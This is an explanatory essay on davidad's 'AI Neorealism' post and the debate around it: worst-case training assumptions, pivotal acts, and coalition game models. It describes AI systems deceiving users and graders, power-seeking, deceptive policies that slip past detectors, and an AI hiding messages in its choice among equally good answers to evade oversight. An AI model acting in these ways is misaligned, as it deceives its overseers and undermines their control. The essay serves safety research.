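# davidad's "AI Neorealism": the threat model and success criterion behind the Open Agency Architecture

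## The post and the debate over how to end the period of greatest AI risk

*AI Neorealism* (2022) is a short post about how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and what would count as a good strategy for preventing one. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, published it on 15 December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers share and debate their work. davidad later became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The post was the third of four related posts that davidad published between 11 and 20 December. The fourth opened with a question from *AI Neorealism* and set out a plan for safe AI called the Open Agency Architecture.

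In the first half of the post, the threat model, davidad describes what a cautious planner should assume about trained AI systems, chiefly that training may have produced the most dangerous of several equally good solutions. In the second half, the success model, davidad says that an AI strategy must help end a dangerous period in history and that enough of the people who make decisions about AI must have reason to prefer it.

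davidad never explains the word "neorealism". In international relations it is the name of a school, Kenneth Waltz's above all, which holds that states compete for security because no authority stands above them. One of the catastrophes that davidad lists is a "security dilemma", a term from that same field, so a link is plausible. It is still conjecture. The word may signal nothing more than a wish to plan for the world as it is.

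Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They choose a training objective, which is a score such as how well the system predicts the next word of a text. A training process then adjusts the numbers inside the system to make that score as good as possible.

Rules that score equally well in training can give different answers on new inputs. Suppose a program has to learn the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 8. "Double each time" and "add 2, then 4, then 6" both fit perfectly, but the first gives 16 as the next number and the second gives 14. The next number is a simple example of an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike those on which the system trained. A training method that tends to land on doubling has an inductive bias toward it, meaning a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

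davidad takes the idea of a Pareto improvement from economics, where it means a change that makes some parties better off and none of those counted worse off. If two people freely swap a coat for a bicycle, both gain, but a neighbour who used to borrow the bicycle loses. The swap is therefore a Pareto improvement only if the neighbour isn't counted.

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an irrecoverable catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The phrase dates to at least December 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, used it in a fundraising post. According to the follow-up *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI wanted developers to build systems with "the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period". Some readers had taken this as advice to do the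 bare minimum of safety work.

### Pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his view of what ending that period would take. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities or more. Yudkowsky argues by elimination. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the big developers all hold back, that only delays the deadline. He argues that building an AI too weak to be dangerous does not help either, comparing it to a sponge, which is harmless but cannot stop a careless lab from destroying the world six months later.

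Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large task that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", in which the AI builds microscopic machines that destroy the graphics processors AI runs on. He adds that he would not actually do this. He wanted an example that was roughly as powerful as the real act would need to be, or slightly more so, and that he could disown if somebody took offence, because every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people can respectably propose in politics.

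Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately hard to meet, and even curing cancer does not qualify. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. Without a strict definition, a grant applicant could connect almost any project to human survival, even a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment.

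Yudkowsky also denied that anyone would find a pivotal act weak enough to be safe, since anything powerful enough to stop every rival is dangerous because of that power. Developers also can't rehearse an act like destroying the world's chips through a thousand failed attempts. They have to train the system at a level where its mistakes do not kill people, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a task it has never tried. An AI that ends the acute risk period therefore does its most important work on out-of-distribution inputs, which is why questions about strategy and training belong in the same post.

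### Critch's two arguments and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, had criticized this way of thinking in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022). He reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab to build AGI should use it to shut down the others by force, for example by hacking them or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Critch argued that merely planning this does harm. The lab has to hire people who can accept an adversarial stance toward everyone else, and such people make poor partners for other institutions and eventually for one another. If the lab does acquire a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them. People who leave the lab also spread word of its plans, which gives rival developers reason to fear for their property and even their physical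 safety, so they race harder.

Critch accepted much of the case for a pivotal act. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the projects probably will if the world lets them all continue. But he denied that the leading lab must therefore be the one to stop them. He expected labs to have surprising capabilities well before AGI, which they could show to influential outsiders who could then help to regulate. He even favoured an emergency capacity to destroy hardware running an AI that has escaped control, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones planning to build it. One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In this reader's view, people support unilateral acts because they do not expect to persuade the United Nations, or anyone like it, to act, not because they have made a logical error.

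Critch made his second argument later in June, in reply to Yudkowsky's list. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes an outcome from the way it comes about. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One institution could impose this system on the world through a pivotal act, or several states and companies could each contribute a part, which Critch called a pivotal process. He thought the process would be safer, because the world changes piece by piece, and easier, because nobody alarms others by trying to change everything alone, but he did not predict that it would succeed. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, and took that as a reason why no single actor should attempt a strong one.

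Yudkowsky replied in the comments, mostly with questions. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", and that a proposal easily sounds less frightening when its steps are vague.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, welcomed processes as an option but objected to ruling out acts in advance. Under Critch's post he suggested a milder act than melting chips: use AGI to build fast-running emulations of human brains, run thousands of copies of the best thinkers, and let them watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally. He worried that extra layers and actors slow down careful projects while careless ones carry on, and make a plan's flaws harder to spot. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer",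 since a cautious policy can be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. When the US drug regulator banned Covid tests early in the pandemic, it avoided whatever harm the tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

Bensinger estimated that if the future is saved, there is a roughly 2 to 5% chance that a process saves it. A commenter on the other side gave about the same odds to planned pivotal acts. The commenter attributed the disagreement to whether people expect AI to develop gradually, which would leave time for many small changes to add up, or in a sudden jump, which would not.

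The replies weaken Critch's example more than his argument. He doesn't say who would control the immune system, so it is hardly a proposal yet, and another reader noted that nobody in the discussion had a process as concrete as the act they wanted it to replace. But Critch's first point, that a lab cannot plan to disable its rivals without frightening them, mostly holds. One commenter objected that a lab with an aligned AGI will ask the AGI what to do, so the lab's earlier intentions hardly matter. This answers Critch only if the rivals trust the lab's AGI beforehand, and they have little reason to.

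### The core question, clause by clause

Six months later, davidad posed what *AI Neorealism* presents as the core question of existential safety: given the threat model, how can people best build AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" and does so "without creating its own catastrophic risks that would be worse than the status quo"?

MIRI describes its goal as ending the acute risk period. This goal is demanding because an AI that harms nobody but leaves other developers free to cause a catastrophe does not achieve it. Yudkowsky's sponge therefore fails here as well.

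To end the period of greatest risk, davidad would use an AI system. This puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to Critch, who stressed that people with AGI need not use it against their rivals. This goal does not require an AI system. MIRI (2024), describing its turn toward policy in 2023, wrote of a possible "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period" and of governments that might now pass meaningful regulation.

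The phrase "helps us" is modest and doesn't specify who "we" are. It fits a system that serves many institutions at least as well as one that acts for a single lab. But the work davidad had in mind was not modest in scale. Five days later, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he pictured the AI spending its first years building "planetary-scale infrastructure".

davidad does not define "ethically". At a minimum the word seems to exclude the sabotage and threats that worried Critch, and it marks the clearest departure from Yudkowsky, whose stated bar was survival. He would accept an AGI that does the job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Some of the missing content comes from the post's test of success, which depends on whether enough AI decision-makers would prefer the strategy if they were well informed.

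In the clause about catastrophic risks, davidad requires only that the AI's risks be no worse than those of carrying on as now. How much risk this permits depends on how dangerous one thinks the present course is. Under the same clause, Yudkowsky, who expects near-certain death on that course, could accept a gamble that someone who puts the danger at 5% would call reckless.

On this reading, davidad keeps the goal of the pivotal act, with AI as the means, and adds Critch's concern for legitimacy and for involving many parties. This comparison is an interpretation, since the post uses neither term, but davidad made the connection later. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which davidad published in August 2023, includes "pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities" among its thirteen problems and links that entry to Critch's essay. davidad accepts there that dangerous capabilities are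 needed, much as Yudkowsky would, and calls for states to negotiate the objectives of such a process without creating a world government. In another entry, davidad writes that people who propose a pivotal process have an ethical duty to bring it as near as they can to a fair Pareto improvement for every citizen. These entries closely fit the interpretation, but they don't prove what davidad had in mind in December 2022. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still uses davidad's list to classify research agendas, with pivotal processes among its headings.

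### Why aligning AI with human values is not the top-level problem

davidad contrasts the core question with two others that many researchers would put first. One is how to align AI with human values, "including all that is good and beautiful". The other is how to build an AI that optimises the world for whatever its operators specify. Work on either could be useful, davidad allows, but probably neither lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that people must complete before the danger passes. The post has only a parenthesis by way of reasons: time is short, and the threat model is harsh.

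The argument about human values is mainly about which problem to solve first. In the 2023 list, davidad argues that specifying the absence of a catastrophe, though hard, is easier than specifying everything people value, and that an AI that only prevented catastrophes would give people more time to solve the harder problem. MIRI's writers held much the same view. Yudkowsky insisted that he did not use "alignment" to mean matching exact human values, and Arbital's entry describes the search for a pivotal act as a search for something that a limited, and therefore safer, AI could do.

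Obedience to operators, by contrast, fails because even perfect obedience would not rule out disaster. In one catastrophe that davidad finds plausible, people permanently take over the world using an AI that does what they intend. In another, an AI faithfully pursues a formal objective that its designers got slightly wrong, with ruinous results.

The drawback of this order is that, for some time, somebody will hold AI strong enough to stop everyone else's while the larger questions about human values are still open. Whether much of what happens during that time is acceptable depends on what "ethically" means.

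The connection between the harsh threat model and all this is less obvious, and davidad does not spell it out. Presumably his reasoning is that if training can yield the most dangerous system compatible with a good score, a wider task creates more unchecked situations in which that system can go wrong. A task with narrow limits, such as one that ends in shutdown by a fixed date, leaves much less to guarantee.

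## The threat model assumes that training picks the most dangerous of equally good solutions

davidad opens the threat model with five kinds of catastrophe, all of which he finds plausible.

- Misuse: people use an AI to destroy the world, or to take it over for good and fix their own values in place. A system that only answers questions could be enough.
- Power-seeking: an AI does the same on its own account, by force. It might have learned a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a language model playing the part of a hostile agent.
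- Economic squeeze: AI systems gradually acquire nearly all means of production through deals that each look innocent, until people have little influence over the future.
- Superpersuasion: AI systems produce words or images that reliably make people adopt the systems' goals. A language model could do this merely by extrapolating from persuasive human writing.
- Security dilemma: new weapons favour whoever attacks first, and military AIs cannot make promises that other AIs believe, so each side does best to strike early and retaliate harder.

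He then plans with a single assumption meant to cover every failure on the list, rather than trying to make each one less likely. A list seems a poor basis for planning because preventing one failure can contribute to another. For example, an AI that developers have successfully trained never to use force against people is one of davidad's candidates for carrying out the economic squeeze. Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, protects against power-seeking but contributes to the security dilemma, because an AI cannot make credible promises if its owners can later redirect it.

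### The assumption and a small example

davidad calls his substitute a "quasi-worst-case assumption". It concerns ties, meaning different functions that do equally well in training. A function here is the complete table of what a system would do for every possible input. davidad assumes that ties go to the functions "with the worst existential-risk implications for the class of worlds" where they may run, perhaps through bad luck in the random numbers with which training starts.

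In symbols, let S(f) be the training score of a function f, and let F* be the set of functions with the highest score. Let R(f, W) be the existential risk from running f in a class of worlds W. Training then returns

f̂ ∈ argmax { R(f, W) : f ∈ F* },

which means a function that has the largest risk among those with the best score.

Suppose a controller reads a river's height on a scale from 1 to 10 and either opens or shuts a floodgate. Training covers heights 1 to 8 and determines the right action at each. Heights 9 and 10 never come up in training, so four functions fit the training data equally well, one for each combination of actions at those two heights. Opening the gate at 9 floods a field, and opening it at 10 floods a town. Two of the four functions open the gate at 10, so a random pick has a 50% chance of flooding the town when the river reaches that height. Under davidad's assumption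 the chance is 100%, because training picks the function that opens the gate at both heights, which also floods the field.

If a controller must also keep the gate shut at 10 to get full marks, two functions still tie, but the worse one only soaks the field.

The difference in risk between a random pick and the worst pick grows quickly with the number of untested inputs. With 30 untested inputs, 2³⁰ functions (about a billion) tie. If exactly one is catastrophic, a random pick would select it about once in a billion tries, whereas davidad's threat model assumes that training always selects it.

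### No credit for good habits, some credit for secrets

Training has inductive biases that favour some solutions over others, and experiments can measure them. If a hundred small controllers all leave the gate shut at heights they were not trained on, that is some reason to expect the next one to do so too. Davidad's threat model does not rely on such evidence, unlike the ones he calls "prosaic". He argues that both the abilities and the biases of networks might change abruptly as they grow. He draws an analogy, which he admits is vague, to the point in evolution when living things began to pass on knowledge through culture. Someone who had studied only genetic inheritance until then would have badly misjudged how fast behaviour could change afterwards.

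The assumption is milder than a full worst case in one respect, because training picks the function that is worst for a whole class of worlds rather than for the actual one. davidad says this leaves room for keeping particular facts about our world secret from a model, however powerful it is.

Whether hiding them helps depends on how one combines risk across the class. Suppose a secret 20-bit code unlocks something dangerous, and the class contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 worlds that differ only in the code. A fixed function that makes one guess is right in exactly one of them. If R is the average over these worlds, the risk from that guess is about one in a million. If R counts only the world where the function does the most harm, secrecy gives no protection, because every guess is right in some world.

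davidad does not say which he means. In the comments under davidad's *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), a post from four days earlier, he allows for scoring a system either "in a Bayesian way, or a worst-case way". Only something like the average makes sense of hiding facts, so it is the natural reading. Even then the protection is thin. A function that gets a thousand guesses succeeds in about one world in a thousand, and if any of its inputs carries the code, it can read the code there.

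### Why functions and not hidden goals

Many researchers describe the danger in terms of what goes on inside a trained system. They fear that training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal could differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. The standard account, which davidad takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, therefore divides alignment into an outer part, choosing an objective that would be good to optimise, and an inner part, making the trained system optimise it.

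davidad divides the work differently, and credits the idea to another researcher, John Wentworth. Developers need a scoring function J that gives a number to a complete policy π, meaning everything the system would do in every situation, such that any policy scoring close to the maximum is desirable. They also need a training method that, with high probability, finds a policy within some small distance ε of that maximum. If they have both, the policy is probably safe, whatever its internal workings look like.

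Hidden goals are then one explanation of why getting within ε is hard. Training measures performance on a finite sample of situations, while J depends on all of them, including the rare ones. After deployment the system meets situations unlike the sample, and its behaviour becomes less optimal. A weak system just makes mistakes, but one that understands the world and plans ahead may competently pursue a different goal. Above some level of capability, davidad expects the gap to matter "in a pretty worst-case-like way". The tie-breaking assumption is much the same expectation stated as a rule.

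Davidad distrusts attempts to find hidden goals by looking inside a network, because one behaviour has many encodings. For example, "n + n" and "2 × n" are different instructions that give the same result for every number. If developers keep training until their detector no longer flags a dangerous policy, they may get the same policy in a form the detector misses. He also thinks goals are the wrong thing to look for. A digital copy of a thoroughly ethical person would be safe even though it was full of inner optimisers. An AI could also kill everyone without having that goal, for example by clumsily removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

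Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied that a detector doesn't have to be perfect. It might only need to make training less likely to find simple deceptive policies, so that it finds the next simplest policy, an honest one, instead. This argument relies on the inductive bias of training, and Jenner and davidad disagree more about whether to rely on that bias at all than about detectors.

Jenner also pointed out that J needs a model of the environment. A policy that could tell this model from the real world might behave well in the model and destroy the real world. davidad agreed that this was a weakness, but guessed that a 1% gap between model and reality could cause only about a 1% chance of such a failure. He was measuring the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in reality. The guess is correct if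 the gap is measured over whole histories of what happens under the policy in question. But a 1% gap at every step can grow to about 63% over a history of 100 steps.

Alex Turner, who comments as TurnTrout, thought it extremely probable that some policies would do harm and still score well on J. davidad agreed that this was true for most choices of J and classed it as a failure to specify the right objective. Turner's point is more serious under davidad's own assumption that training picks the most dangerous of equally good solutions, because a planner then has to expect a harmful policy if even one reaches the top score.

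### Removing ties, or checking the winner

davidad draws two remedies from the assumption. Developers can build safety guarantees into the objective, so that no function scores well without them, as with the gate at height 10. His example is a guarantee that the system shuts down within a fixed time, with a probability as close to certainty as one likes.

Developers can also prove something about the particular function that training produced. They then need to check only that this controller keeps the gate shut at 10, rather than rule out every bad controller. davidad names model-checking, in which a computer examines every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. He also names regret bounds, which are proven limits on how far a system falls short of the best possible performance, and policy certificates, which state such a limit for a policy before it runs. These methods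 all require a precise objective and a mathematical model of the world. He expected even calculating bounds on J to be extremely hard, and hoped that AI could speed up the work without being able to corrupt the result.

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, davidad describes a stricter way of removing ties, which applies to an AI's answers instead of its training. He imagines asking a superintelligence inside a sealed computer system to design a face mask. Many masks would meet the same targets for cost, weight and efficiency, and the AI could hide a message in its choice among them. Twenty free yes-or-no details would allow about a million equally good masks, enough to carry a 20-bit message. The specification would therefore rank perhaps 50 further criteria, such as the smoothest shape, until the AI could prove that only one best answer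 remained. The AI could then choose only whether to answer. davidad guesses that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

An AI model wrote the episode's introduction, which lists these specifications under the current state of the Safeguarded AI programme. In the conversation, davidad says they would be possible "in principle, if there were enough time".

### Real training is not an adversary

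As a forecast, the assumption that training picks the most dangerous solution is surely false. Ordinary training starts from random numbers and improves a score, with no search for catastrophe, so if one function in a billion is disastrous, expecting training to produce that one is wildly pessimistic. davidad uses the assumption for planning, much as a locksmith plans for burglars who know how the lock works. This makes sense when a single failure is irreversible and nobody knows the real odds. The drawback is that developers may reject methods that would have worked and spend years on proofs they did not need. Both mistakes do the most harm when time is short, as davidad believed it was.

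Taken literally, the assumption may apply to few actual systems, because it concerns solutions with exactly equal scores. Exact ties are common among all conceivable functions, since changing what a function does on an untested input leaves its score the same. But adjusting a real network's parameters to change one answer usually shifts many others slightly, and training tends to stop before it reaches the best possible score. The assumption can be extended to near ties, as davidad did when he asked only for a policy within ε of the maximum, but this lets in more bad functions. If a million training examples count equally and ε is a thousandth of the total score, a function can get 1,000 of them completely wrong and still qualify.

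### davidad changes his mind

By 2026 davidad thought that training leans toward good solutions. He defended this view in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns for slower AI development. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits the structure of the world.

davidad sorts his own beliefs into periods. From 1999 to 2012 he held that a mind superhuman in every field would be superhuman in morality too. DeepMind's game-playing programs shook this belief. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without a single human game and beat the version that had learned from people, which suggested to him that an AI could acquire dangerous strategic skill with no human values attached. He dates this darker view to 2016 to 2023, the period in which he wrote the threat model. He still thinks that skill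 and morality can come apart. But he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, the concept of good included.

In davidad's 2022 terms, this is a claim about inductive bias: of the functions that fit the data, training tends to produce ones that encode an understanding of what is good. He had refused to rely on evidence about inductive biases because they might change abruptly with scale. He now reports such a change, a "phase transition" for the better somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The old worry remains, because if scaling can transform a system's character once, it can presumably do so again.

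Most of his evidence comes from conversation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had looked for wisdom in new language models since GPT-2 and had not found it in any up to OpenAI's o3, which he called "a pathological liar". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first that seemed to him to be moving toward it. He also cites experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code went on to praise Hitler. davidad infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training on one virtue should strengthen the others. He argues that rewarding a model for passing automatic tests pushes it toward deception, because cheating is one way to pass, and that having it judge its own work against good principles pushes it away from deception.

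In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), davidad discussed how much danger remains with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety. davidad put the risk at 5 to 8% and called it unacceptable. He claimed that current models are "in the right basin", meaning that further reflection would probably carry them to good values, but he did not claim that they already behave well reliably. He regards an AI's self-improvement as a form of reflection, so he now wants more self-improvement.

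By July his estimate was below 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022. He splits it into five possibilities of about 1% each: he is wrong about wisdom, someone engineers a deadly disease, a military AI strikes first, two strong but violent coalitions go to war, or solar farms crowd out the farmland that feeds people. These figures are personal judgements with no calculation behind them. Most of the routes he listed in 2022 have a counterpart in this list, but superpersuasion, which resembles what his critics fear has happened to him, does not.

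### The replies

Alfour objected that Claude Opus regularly deceives him, in chat and when writing code, and that giving it more power would go terribly. davidad agreed that models often deceive their users. He blamed crude rewards in training and the adversarial instructions that companies give the models, and said that a model can learn what is good without yet acting on it robustly. This reply makes his thesis hard to test, because good behaviour counts as support for it while bad behaviour counts only against the training method. Alfour wanted different evidence, such as solutions to long-standing moral quandaries that become common knowledge. davidad expects much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas to dissolve by 2032.

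Alfour's other objection was about davidad himself. Alfour argued that people who spend long enough with anything take on its associations and tastes, and have almost no defence against this. davidad had said that his confidence in a natural concept of good returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it", and Alfour had expected this. davidad conceded much of the objection, saying that he would have stayed away from language models if he had put his own epistemic integrity first, and that some people should remain uninfluenced by them. He later told podcast listeners not to update on the strength of his conviction, because he could not pass on the experience behind it.

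In the comments, davidad advised people to insist on honesty from models and learn to detect ever subtler deceptions. Alfour thought this advice was harmful because when a person stops finding lies, the more likely reason is that they can no longer notice them. davidad answered that he still found subtle deceptions every day. Vals questioned more broadly whether impressions like these should outweigh the case for a pause, which would lower the risk under many different views of how AI works.

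One LessWrong reader argued that either language models had misled davidad, who understood the dangers better than almost anyone, or he was right and the technical problem of alignment was basically solved. Others thought there were more than two possibilities. davidad might be overconfident for ordinary reasons, such as growing fond of something he had spent so much time with. Or the models might behave well because researchers had worked hard on them, which doesn't guarantee that later models will. These explanations are more convincing than either of the first reader's. Even a thousand hours of conversation mostly covers situations in which the model has little power, so it could miss dangerous behavior that appears only when the model has more.

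Experiments can distinguish motives that look alike in conversation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models do what they believe their grader rewards. A model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader prefers it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that the user wants that style too. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. A model that seeks reward should then follow the grader. The same method could measure other traits that are hard to test because models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

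If models that had trained longer on automatic tests sided more with the grader, that would support davidad's diagnosis of o3 and count against any hope that training produces good character by default. It would also give planners a more specific threat to prepare for than the worst case, since a model that does whatever its grader rewards is only as dangerous as the grader's mistakes allow. Testing davidad's hopeful claim would require a different experiment that follows models trained mainly to judge their own work against good principles and checks whether they drift the other way.

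## The success criterion asks whether enough AI decision-makers would prefer the strategy

Proofs and guarantees take time and money, so somebody has to want them enough to provide both. davidad's definition of a good AI strategy accounts for this. The strategy must be "a strong Pareto improvement" for an "implementation-adequate coalition" of the people whose decisions about AI matter, compared with what would happen otherwise. He measures the improvement by what these people actually want, assuming they are as well informed as is feasible.

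davidad compares strategy profiles, which are complete lists of what every decision-maker does. The comparison is therefore between a world in which the coalition adopts the strategy together and a world in which everyone carries on as before. He leaves "strong" undefined. The natural reading is that every member of the coalition gains, rather than one member gaining while the others merely don't lose.

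The coalition is roughly a weighted majority. davidad doesn't explain what gives a decision-maker weight, but computing power, skilled staff and legal authority are obvious candidates, and a government could easily outweigh a company. The weight the coalition needs must depend on the strategy. If a single careless outsider can still cause a catastrophe, a bare majority isn't enough unless the strategy lets the coalition stop outsiders or withstand them.

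Because davidad insists on decision-makers' actual preferences, the criterion rules out plans that work only if powerful people have nobler aims than they do. If a chief executive wants market share and a ministry wants military advantage, the strategy has to offer them those things or something they want more, such as staying alive. The criterion allows only their beliefs to be idealised, and only as far as real evidence could change them.

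In symbols, let wᵢ be the weight of decision-maker i and q the weight that is enough. Let uᵢ(s) and uᵢ(d) be the value that i puts on the outcome of the strategy and of the default. The strategy passes if there is a coalition K for which

Σ wᵢ ≥ q, summed over the members of K, and

Eᵢ[uᵢ(s)] > Eᵢ[uᵢ(d)] for every member i of K,

where Eᵢ is the average that i would expect after seeing all the evidence that anyone could feasibly provide.

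This condition doesn't protect people outside K. It can be met even if a developer left out of the coalition goes bankrupt, and it gives no weight to the billions of people who make no decisions about AI, unless coalition members happen to care about them. Apart from that, only the word "ethically" in davidad's core question covers their interests. The 2022 test doesn't include the fairness to all citizens that he called for in his 2023 list, which is a much harder condition to meet.

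### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C hold weights of 40, 35 and 25, and a strategy passes if developers with a combined weight of at least 60 prefer it. If all three carry on as now, each expects a 70% chance of earning 100 and a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses everything. The default is worth 0.70 × 100 = 70 to each of them. Under a safe strategy each earns only 80, but the risk of catastrophe falls to 5%, so the strategy is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. The strategy passes because all three prefer it to the default.

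Now suppose A puts the default risk at 5%. A then values the default at 95 and refuses the strategy. B and C together have exactly 60, which is enough to go ahead without A, but if B agrees with A, C has only 25 and the strategy isn't adopted. The strategy still passes the test if feasible evidence would convince A and B that the default risk is above 24%, because the test concerns what they would prefer if they were informed. At 24%, the default is worth 76, the same as the strategy. If the best feasible evidence would only bring them to 15%, they would still refuse and the strategy would fail the test.

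The coalition can also pass the test at C's expense. If the safe strategy leaves C with 30 instead of 80, C expects 28.5 rather than 70, but A and B both still gain, and their combined weight of 75 is enough to pass.

davidad wrote that the strategy should improve on the default "(or other)" profile. If "other" means every available alternative, there may be no good strategy at all. Take three safe strategies, X, Y and Z. A ranks them X, Y, Z, while B's order is Y, Z, X and C's is Z, X, Y. Any two developers have enough weight. A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X, so some adequate coalition always wants to switch. Beating the default is the more workable requirement.

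### Why a strategy need not be competitive

Safety researchers often require a safe method to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than the unsafe one and is nearly as capable, since a developer who accepts a large handicap will lose to rivals who don't. In the example, developers who adopt the safe strategy give up 20% of earnings, so it would probably fail that requirement. It passes davidad's test because the developers act together and each counts a lower chance of catastrophe as a benefit. They could give up as much as 26% and still be better off. For this reason, davidad was optimistic about negotiations over strategies that pass the test, once such strategies "become clear", even if they are not competitive in the usual sense.

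If a strategy instead fails the criterion, every group that would want it, even after seeing the evidence, has too little weight to carry it out. Somebody then has to force the rest, who are by definition strong enough to block it. davidad calls this relying on "unrealistic governance victories". The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on where the weights come from. A law that fines developers for following the default changes their payoffs, so a strategy that failed before the law could pass after it. If the government that passes the law is itself one of the decision-makers, its preferences were already part of the calculation.

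A bigger gap in the test is that a profile can be better for every member of the coalition and still be unstable, because each member does better by being the only one to leave. Suppose A and B follow the safe strategy while C quietly goes back to the default. C might win some of their customers and earn 120, and with only one developer following the default, the risk might be 15%. C then expects 0.85 × 120 = 102, well above the 76 it would expect if it stayed. A and B, who bear the same risk and have lost customers, might earn 60 each and expect 51. They would be better off if all three went back to the default, where everyone gets 70.

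An agreement could survive if the others were likely to notice cheating. If they catch C early and everyone returns to the default, C gets 70. C does better by cheating unless the chance of being caught is above about 81%.

### The game model in the 2024 thesis

davidad took up stability in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the thesis he wrote for the ARIA programme. Its most ambitious hope is a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium", a situation in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Two players each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over.

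Safe systems bring in only a share α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, and this lasts for T years, until the danger is past. After that the players can use everything. Money now is worth more than money later, so davidad discounts each year by a factor γ. The share of total value that a player keeps is then

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

He sets γ to 1/1.0533, based on the US interest rate at the time. In his hopeful case, the restrictions last 10 years and safe systems earn 16.9% of the unconstrained value. Those 10 years account for about 41% of all discounted value, so α is about 66%.

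The other inputs are assumptions as well. A mainstream design ends in an accident half the time and a safe one 0.6% of the time, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, and losing to such an AI is worth 0.1. Losing to a safe design costs almost nothing, since davidad assumes that its benefits would be shared and gives the loser 99% of the winner's value. Equal choices give equal chances of winning, while a player who chooses safety alone wins only 5% of the time. In the hopeful case, each player's own expected payoffs are these:

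| | The other chooses safe | The other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by making the same choice as the other. If the other chooses safety, matching them yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the other chooses mainstream AI, it yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is stable for both players to choose safety or for both to choose mainstream AI. Based on the unrounded payoffs, safety is the better choice only for a player who is at least 57% sure that the other will choose it too.

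When α falls below about 0.51, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both players prefer mutual safety to a mutual race, but each does even better by racing while the other holds back, as in the three-developer example. Below about 0.28 it becomes a deadlock, in which both prefer a mutual race to mutual safety. A strategy in a deadlock fails davidad's 2022 test. In a prisoner's dilemma it passes, but the players won't keep to it because each gains by racing. It also passes in a stag hunt, where they can keep to it because neither gains by racing alone.

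### Fifteen years and five percent

davidad's targets follow from this model. Cooperation becomes possible, he argues, if scientists around the world agree that the safe route would take less than 15 years and keep more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He also marked where he thought opinion stood and where a successful programme might move it. The equations give the following values of α:

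| | Years needed (T) | Share kept meanwhile (α₀) | Total share kept (α) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |
| Exactly at the targets | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |

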